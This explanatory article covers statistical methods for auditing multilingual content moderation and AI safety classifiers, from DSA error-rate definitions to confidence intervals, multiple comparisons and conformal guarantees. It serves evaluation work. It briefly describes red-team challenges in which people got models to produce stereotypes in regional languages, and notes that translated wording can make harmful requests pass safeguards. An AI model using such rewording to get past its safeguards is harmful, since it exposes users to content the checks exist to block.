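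The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* in 2026. It advises against relying on a single aggregate score. It recommends breaking results down by language, dialect or script, type of harm, method of attack and disagreement between raters, and checking judge models separately in each language. The advice covers CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons and advanced cyberattacks. The forum wants test prompts in these areas kept private because they may contain dangerous details. An outside auditor could then see the aggregate results but could not check, for example, whether the Hausa prompts made sense. The forum proposes standard datasheets that describe the test's threat model, baseline and cultural assumptions without revealing the prompts.

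### What counts as an error under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish regular reports on how they moderate content. Since February 2024, these reports should include the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation, according to the European Commission. Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must break down the accuracy indicators by each of the EU's 24 official languages, including Maltese and Irish, for which few other published tests exist.

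Very large platforms and search engines report twice a year, and other services at least once a year. The first reports in a common format were due in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). A common format makes the numbers easier to find, but they are comparable only if the platforms also count errors in the same way.

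Suppose a platform has 100,000 posts in one language, of which 1,000 break its rules. Its automated system removes 600 of these and also removes 200 harmless posts. Users appeal 40 of the wrong removals and 30 of the correct ones, and the platform decides every appeal correctly. Error rates for the system's decisions then range from 0.2% (the share of harmless posts removed) to 57% (the share of appeals that succeed).

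| Definition of the error rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts removed, as a share of harmless posts | 200 / 99,000 | 0.2% |
| All wrong decisions, as a share of all posts | 600 / 100,000 | 0.6% |
| Reversed removals, as a share of all removals | 40 / 800 | 5% |
| Wrong removals, as a share of all removals | 200 / 800 | 25% |
| Harmful posts missed, as a share of harmful posts | 400 / 1,000 | 40% |
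| Reversed removals, as a share of appeals | 40 / 70 | 57% |

Two platforms running identical systems could publish different figures, one the 5% and the other the 25%. A platform can calculate the third rate and the last one from its own records, but it needs people to label a sample of posts to calculate the others.

Some services do not regard their automated tools as having an error rate. The Irish mobile phone company 48 uses automated tools to flag posts on its small customer forum for moderators. It says accuracy and error rates "do not apply" because people make the final decisions. People at 48 review every post before publication, so they can catch what the tools miss. On a platform where people see only the flagged posts, the same approach would not count any of the harmful posts that the tools failed to flag.

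Platforms also enforce different rules, so a removal can be correct on one platform and a mistake on another. According to the European Commission, 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced their own terms and conditions.

### Why appeals are a poor guide in Maltese

The Commission reports that users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems since the Act began to apply, and that platforms reversed 30% of them, or about 50 million. Those 50 million reversals are a rough minimum for the number of mistakes, because they include only those that users contested and platforms admitted.

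The share of users who appeal may differ between languages. In the example above, 20% of users whose posts were wrongly removed appealed. Suppose the system makes the same decisions in Maltese, but only 5% of those users appeal, perhaps because they find the explanation or the appeal form hard to understand. Reversals would fall from 40 to 10, or from 5% to 1.25% of removals. The system would appear four times as accurate in Maltese only because fewer users appealed.

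Users can also take disputes to independent bodies. Eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. The 52% is not an error rate either, because people are more likely to pursue a dispute they expect to win. Even if the cases were spread evenly over the EU's 24 official languages, there would be only about 75 per language.

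Most appeals concern content that a platform removed, so an auditor can learn little about recall from them. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body, is a partial exception. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, including disputes over potentially harmful content that a platform left up. But it learns of a missed post only if somebody sees it, recognises the violation and pursues the case.

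National figures cannot fill the gap in Maltese. Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* describes a template that includes accuracy indicators for automated tools and breaks data down by type of content, member state and month. But a post from Malta may be in Maltese, English or Italian, and most posts from Ireland are in English. The Malta Communications Authority's *DSC Annual Activity Report 2025* records nine complaints passed on to regulators in other EU countries, which would be too few to estimate an error rate even if all concerned posts in Maltese.

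A platform can produce a better figure by having Maltese speakers re-check a random sample of posts, including posts it left up. It should also publish the sample size. If the speakers check 50 removed posts and find two mistakes, the estimated share of wrong removals is 4%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%.

### What deployed systems reveal and companies leave out

Data from deployed systems can show how several safeguards work together. OpenAI ran its main safety tests on the model alone, without the classifiers that also protect users. The Frontier Model Forum says it is unclear whether failures outside English come from the model, the classifiers or both, and recommends testing the model and the finished product separately.

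Suppose a model answers 10% of harmful requests in English and 30% in Hausa, and a classifier misses 10% of the resulting harmful answers in English and 50% in Hausa.

| | English | Hausa | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 10% | 30% | 3 |
| Model and classifier | 1% | 15% | 15 |

Testing the model alone would greatly understate the gap between the two languages. Testing the finished product on benchmark prompts would show the gap for those prompts, but only real traffic shows how often the safeguards fail for actual users.

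Real messages also contain language that benchmarks leave out. In the joint test, Canada's annotators noted that the Farsi prompts were formal, while native speakers might write to a chatbot informally. They also noted that people writing Telugu online often mix in Latin or Devanagari script. Even a small change in wording can make a harmful request sound harmless. One English prompt was a request to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word for "copy".

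People who know a language can find such failures without access to a company's traffic. The Frontier Model Forum describes a challenge organised by Singapore in which more than 350 participants from nine Asian countries tried to get language models to produce stereotypes in regional languages. They succeeded more than 1,000 times. Because the participants were looking for failures, the results show what kinds of stereotypes the models produce, but not how often ordinary users encounter them.

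Companies have the traffic data to estimate that rate, but outsiders see only what the companies publish. Leaving out some languages can make the published results look better even if the safeguards work equally well in all of them. Suppose a developer tests 20 languages with 50 harmful prompts each, and the true refusal rate is 90% in every one. If it publishes only the ten highest scores, they will average about 93%, because picking the highest scores favors languages where chance raised the result.

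Readers can sometimes calculate the average score for languages that a developer doesn't report separately. If a developer reports an average of 90% over 20 languages and separate scores for 15 of them that average 93%, the other five must average (20 × 90 − 15 × 93) / 5, or 81%.

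## How to state the uncertainty of per-language estimates

Most of the per-language scores that developers and researchers publish come without a confidence interval. To add one, an auditor must choose a formula that works for small samples, count the independent items correctly and adjust for the number of languages compared. Even then, the interval accounts only for sampling error.

### Four intervals for 50 messages

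Suppose a classifier catches 45 of 50 harmful messages in one language and 50 of 50 in another. The normal interval used so far is p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the measured recall. There are three common alternatives.

The Wilson interval contains every true recall that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one, with the standard error calculated from the true recall instead of the measured one. With z = 1.96, its limits are

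[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval excludes any true recall that would produce a result at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, less than 2.5% of the time. The Bayesian interval usually starts by treating every recall from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After s catches in n harmful messages, the updated probabilities for the recall follow a Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

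| Interval | 45 of 50 caught | 50 of 50 caught | Coverage with 50 messages and a true recall of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 81.7% to 98.3% | 100% to 100% | 88% |
| Wilson | 78.6% to 95.7% | 92.9% to 100% | 97% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 78.2% to 96.7% | 92.9% to 100% | 97% |
| Bayesian | 78.6% to 95.6% | 93.0% to 99.95% | 97% |

If the classifier catches all 50 messages in a sample, the normal interval has zero width, which would imply that the sample proves perfect recall. In other samples too, when the interval excludes the true recall, it is usually too high. If true recall is 90%, about 11% of samples of 50 contain two misses or fewer, and the normal interval for those samples lies entirely above 90%.

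Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* against using normal intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. They simulated 80,000 test sets of 3 to 100 questions, with true accuracy spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also did badly. Wilson and Bayesian intervals had about the right coverage, and Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. They accept that normal intervals work with thousands of items, but don't give a safe minimum because it depends on the case.

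F1 needs a different method because it is not a simple average. Bowyer and colleagues recommend drawing many plausible sets of shares for the four outcomes (true and false positives and negatives), calculating F1 for each set, and using the middle 95% of the results as the interval. In their simulations, these intervals had close to the right coverage, while bootstrap intervals were again too narrow.

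### What no misses in 50 can prove

An auditor who finds no misses usually wants only an upper bound on the miss rate. If the true miss rate is f, the chance of no misses in 50 messages is (1 − f)^50. This falls to 5% at f = 5.8%, so the one-sided 95% upper bound is 5.8%. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval in the table has a higher upper bound, 7.1%, because it puts only half of the 5% error probability on that side.

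Showing a lower miss rate takes many more messages. Even if an auditor finds no misses, they need to check 59 harmful messages to show that the miss rate is below 5%, 299 to show it is below 1%, and 2,995 to show it is below 0.1%. A report of "no failures found" should therefore give the number of messages checked.

### Ten answers to one prompt

These formulas assume independent items. If a model answers the same prompt ten times, the answers tend to be alike, and ten answers contain less information than answers to ten different prompts. The design effect measures the loss:

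design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of responses per prompt and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between prompts. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

Suppose an auditor runs 315 prompts ten times each and ρ is 0.7. The design effect is 7.3, so the 3,150 responses are equivalent to about 432 independent ones. More runs per prompt would add little, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 315 / 0.7, or 450. AfriGuard, the African benchmark described earlier, has two harmful prompts per scenario. If ρ were 0.3, its roughly 500 harmful prompts in a language would be equivalent to about 385 independent ones.

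This calculation applies when the auditor wants to know about prompts in general. If the auditor wants only the score on a fixed list of prompts, the choice of prompts adds no uncertainty, so only the variation between runs matters. Keller and colleagues show that the usual formula gives intervals that are too wide in this case.

A cluster bootstrap handles several responses to the same prompt without a formula. The auditor draws whole prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the responses to each one, recalculates the rate, and repeats this perhaps 2,000 times. The middle 95% of these rates is the 95% confidence interval. The method needs a reasonable number of prompts.

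Qiu (2026) tested this in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* with mathematics problems generated from templates. Each test had 100 problems, drawn from between ten and 100 templates.

| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, ordinary 95% interval | Coverage, cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
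| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval stayed about the same width while the true spread more than tripled. On a coding benchmark, where all 40 tasks in a test could come from a single software project, the cluster bootstrap's coverage fell to zero.

Qiu got better results by estimating ρ from other data and widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage on the concentrated tests back to between 93% and 98%. An auditor could estimate ρ in a language with many labels and use it in one with few, if the prompts and responses are similarly varied in both. The correction worked less well for the chance of at least one success in 16 tries, where coverage was only 76% with ten templates. Attack success rates that allow several tries are the same kind of measure, so their intervals need separate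 checks.

### Comparing languages prompt by prompt

Results for the same prompt in 200 languages aren't independent either, because a few unusually hard prompts would lower the score in every language. With 50 prompts and a correlation of 0.3 between languages, the design effect for the average over all languages is 60.7, so an average of 10,000 results is about as precise as one of 165 independent results.

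Using the same prompts in each language helps when comparing languages. Suppose a classifier catches 45 of 50 prompts in language A and 40 of the same 50 prompts translated into language B.

| | Caught in B | Missed in B |
|---|---|---|
| Caught in A | 39 | 6 |
| Missed in A | 1 | 4 |

Treating the two results as separate samples gives a margin of error of 14 points on the 10-point difference. A paired analysis uses the prompts on which the languages differ. If b prompts succeed only in A and c only in B, the variance of the difference is

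[ (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)² ] / n,

which gives a margin of 10 points. That is narrower because difficult prompts lower both scores and cancel out of the difference. The evidence is still weak, since only seven prompts distinguish the languages. If the classifier were equally good in both, a split of 6 to 1 or more in either direction would happen 12.5% of the time.

Pairing works only with prompts that exist in both languages, so it measures how the classifier handles the same request in each. To compare how well the classifier protects the two groups of users, an auditor needs a sample of each group's own messages, and those samples cannot be paired.

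### Lists of the worst languages

If true recall is 90% in all 200 languages and the auditor checks 50 harmful messages in each, the lowest measured recall will typically be 76% or 78%. A published list of the ten lowest-scoring languages would look alarming even though true recall is the same in all of them. If the auditor tested new messages in those ten, their average would probably be about 90%.

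A list of the lowest-scoring languages is unreliable even when some languages are truly worse. If true recall is 75% in five languages and 90% in the other 195, about nine languages will have a measured recall of 80% or lower. On average, four of those nine will have a true recall of 75%, and five will have a true recall of 90% but unlucky samples.

Simultaneous intervals are wide enough that, 95% of the time, all 200 contain their true values. The simplest version, the Bonferroni method, splits the 5% risk of error equally among the 200 languages, which gives each a 99.975% interval. The Wilson formula is too inaccurate at such a high level of confidence, so the auditor should use Clopper–Pearson intervals. For a language that scores 76%, the ordinary 95% interval runs from 62% to 87%, which seems to rule out 90%, but the simultaneous interval runs from 50% to 93%, which does not. The wider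 intervals make real failures harder to find. A language has to score 70% or lower before the auditor can exclude a recall of 90%, and one with a true recall of 75% will score that low only about a quarter of the time.

An auditor choosing where to look next can accept some false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of flagged languages that are false alarms. For each language, the auditor calculates the probability of a result at least as bad as the observed one if recall were 90%. The auditor then ranks these probabilities from lowest to highest and compares each with a limit equal to its rank times the accepted rate, divided by the number of languages. For a rate of 10% and 200 languages, the limit is 0.05% times the rank.

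| Rank | Misses in 50 | Chance of this many or more at 90% recall | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.002% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 15 | 0.007% | 0.10% |
| 3 | 14 | 0.03% | 0.15% |
| 4 | 13 | 0.10% | 0.20% |
| 5 | 12 | 0.32% | 0.25% |
| 6 | 11 | 0.94% | 0.30% |

The fourth language is the last one within its limit, so the auditor flags the first four. Using the simultaneous Clopper–Pearson intervals, the auditor would have flagged only the first two. The guarantee holds if the results are independent or positively correlated in certain ways.

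The count of comparisons should include every test the auditor ran. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) used paired tests to compare how well models' stated confidence worked across languages. With one way of eliciting confidence, 46 of 84 comparisons were significant, and with another, ten were. At the usual 5% level, about four of 84 would be significant by chance if the languages did not differ, so chance could explain a good part of the ten but little of the 46. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), which includes safety tests, applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to its main tests and labelled the rest exploratory.

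Each language's rank needs an interval too. An auditor can count how many languages have simultaneous intervals entirely below a given language's interval, and how many have intervals entirely above it. These counts give the highest and lowest true ranks the language could have. In the example where every language has 90% recall, the intervals nearly always overlap, so the language with the lowest score could rank anywhere from 1st to 200th. Publishing that range would stop readers from treating the order as a finding.

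The most direct way to avoid selection bias is to choose the suspicious languages from one sample and estimate their recall from a new one, leaving out the old messages. Auditors who check results as labels arrive also need a confidence sequence, as described earlier.

### Errors outside the interval

An interval describes how the estimate would vary if the auditor repeated the same procedure with a new sample. It leaves out errors that every repetition would share, such as those caused by mistranslated prompts or a judge that misses indirect threats.

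A sensitivity range shows how much such an error could change the estimate. The auditor recalculates the estimate under alternative assumptions and reports the lowest and highest results. The table gives this range for a test in which the classifier caught 45 of 50 translated prompts.

| Possible error | Assumption | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | All 50 prompts are harmful and typical of traffic | 90% |
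| Translation | Two of the missed prompts lost their harmful meaning | 45 / 48 = 94% |
| Annotator disagreement | Four disputed prompts that the classifier caught are harmless | 41 / 46 = 89% |
| Unrepresentative test | 20% of harmful messages mix in English, and the test has none like them | 72% to 92% |

The last row shows the range of overall recall without assuming how well the classifier handles mixed messages. If the classifier misses all of them, overall recall is 0.8 × 90%, or 72%. If it catches all of them, overall recall is 92%. Labelling a few dozen mixed messages would narrow this range more than doubling the number of labelled ordinary messages would.

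Judge bias can be handled the same way. In the earlier example, a judge flagged 7.7% of responses, and the corrected unsafe rate was 10%. If the judge's recall could be from 40% to 60% and its specificity from 96% to 98%, the corrected rate ranges from 6.6% to 15%. If the judge's error rates are estimated from human labels, part of this uncertainty is sampling error and should be included in the interval, as Lee and colleagues recommend. The sensitivity range is for uncertainty that those labels can't resolve, such as whether the judge makes the same errors on different prompts.

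A sensitivity range shows how much an estimate changes under different assumptions. Nobody knows how likely each assumption is, so the range can't be read as a 95% interval. The auditor should report the two separately and list the assumptions beside the range.

A range calculated from old data doesn't account for later changes to the model, so the auditor can only state the version and date tested, then test again after a change. Retesting a classifier takes little work because the labels on the old messages remain valid, but for refusal behaviour, people have to label the new model's responses.

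### A guarantee on average and a guarantee for one language

Developers sometimes offer a guarantee instead of an estimate, such as a guarantee that a system will make mistakes on at most 10% of items. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (Vangala and Vangala, 2026) tested such a guarantee on news topics in 16 African languages and on the sentiment of tweets in 14. The system labels an item only when it is confident and sends the rest to a person.

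The threshold comes from conformal prediction. For each of n labelled calibration items, the system records 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct label. It sorts these scores from lowest to highest and uses the one at position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up, as the cutoff. For a new item, it keeps every label whose score is at or below the cutoff, and it labels the item automatically only if exactly one label remains. If the calibration items and new items come from the same population, the correct label is kept at least 90% of the time on average.

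With one threshold for all languages, the system kept the correct label for 90.2% of news articles overall, but for only 77.5% in Somali. Using a separate threshold for each language brought every language to between 89.1% and 91.0%. It also raised the share of Somali articles sent to a person from 9.5% to 42.9%.

With 20 calibration items per language, the average was 90.4%, but the standard deviation between runs was 6 points. It fell to about 3 points with 100 items and 2 points with 200. The promised 90% is an average over all the calibration samples that a developer might have drawn, but the developer uses only one sample for each deployed language.

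The method's theory shows how different the two guarantees are. With 20 items, the cutoff is the 19th smallest score. If the scores have no ties, the share of items whose correct label is kept follows a Beta(19, 2) distribution, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points, close to what Vangala and Vangala observed. That share would fall below 90% in about 39% of deployments and below 80% in 7%. With 100 items, it would fall below 80% in only about 0.2% of deployments.

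A developer can instead promise that a given deployment has a 95% chance of reaching 90%. This takes at least 29 calibration items, even if the cutoff is the largest score among them. With 100 items, the cutoff has to be the 96th smallest score instead of the 91st, so the system sends more items to people.

Neither guarantee holds if the calibration sample is unrepresentative. When Vangala and Vangala calibrated on the tweet dataset's official development set and tested on its official test set, the figure was 79.8% for Moroccan Arabic and 84.8% for both Algerian Arabic and Nigerian Pidgin. Random splits of the same tweets gave 90% in all three. The official sets evidently differed from each other, and a company's past and future traffic may too.

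If 2% of messages are harmful, a safety classifier could miss all of them and still be right 98% of the time. A developer who wants to promise 90% recall therefore has to calibrate on harmful messages alone, which are much harder to find than harmless ones.

### What official guidance asks for

Government guidance now asks for intervals but leaves many of these choices to the evaluator. The body that ran the joint test in ten languages has since changed its name and published advice for outside evaluators, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends that they

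- report standard errors, confidence intervals or Bayesian intervals;
- calculate in advance how many items they need;
- check automatic judges against human labels on a representative sample;
- consider worst-case figures, instead of averages, when assessing risk;
- record the model version, the provider and all settings.

The last item matters because providers can serve a degraded version of the same model, which changes its behaviour in ways that average scores may not reveal. The advice mainly covers capability tests and excludes refusal tests and the interpretation of results, so a safety auditor has to adapt it.

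This section builds on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which the agency opened for comment until March 31, 2026. The draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run tests, and analyze and report results. NIST describes these practices as preliminary and voluntary.

In their separate statistical guide, Keller and colleagues ask evaluators to define the accuracy they are estimating and to disclose the assumptions behind their analysis. They also demonstrate mixed models, which resemble the item response model described earlier. In tests with 22 language models, these often gave narrower intervals than simple averages did, but they require more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data.

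### A filled-in report line

An auditor can put all of this into a standard entry for each language. The entry should allow "not estimated", because readers may take an empty cell to mean that nothing is wrong, and may mistake a prediction from other languages for a measurement. When a sample contains no harmful messages, "not estimated" is the only correct entry for the direct estimate of recall.

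For example, a classifier caught 45 of 50 harmful messages in Orvani, a fictional language, and a regression across languages predicted 84% recall. True recall varies around the regression's predictions with a standard deviation of 5 points, so the direct estimate of 90% gets a weight of 0.58 when combined with the prediction.

| Field | Entry for Orvani |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Recall of classifier version 3.1, at its operating threshold, on harmful messages that Orvani speakers sent in October 2026, under version 5 of the policy |
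| Items | 2,500 messages, drawn by simple random sampling from those that software identified as Orvani; 50 harmful |
| Labels | One speaker read all 2,500; a second, from another region, read the 97 marked harmful; a third settled 50 disagreements |
| Method | Wilson interval for direct estimates; Fay–Herriot model for the combined estimate; no judge model |
| Direct estimate of recall | 90% (95% interval 79% to 96%) |
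| Model-based estimate of recall | 87% (95% interval 81% to 94%) |
| False positive rate | 98 of 2,450 harmless messages, 4.0% (95% interval 3.3% to 4.9%) |
| Known gaps | The software misses messages that mix Orvani with English; the second speaker did not check messages first marked harmless |
| Sensitivity range for recall | 72% to 92%, if mixed messages are 20% of harmful ones |
| Recall in Latin script | Not estimated (three harmful messages) |
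| Resistance to deliberate attack | Not estimated |
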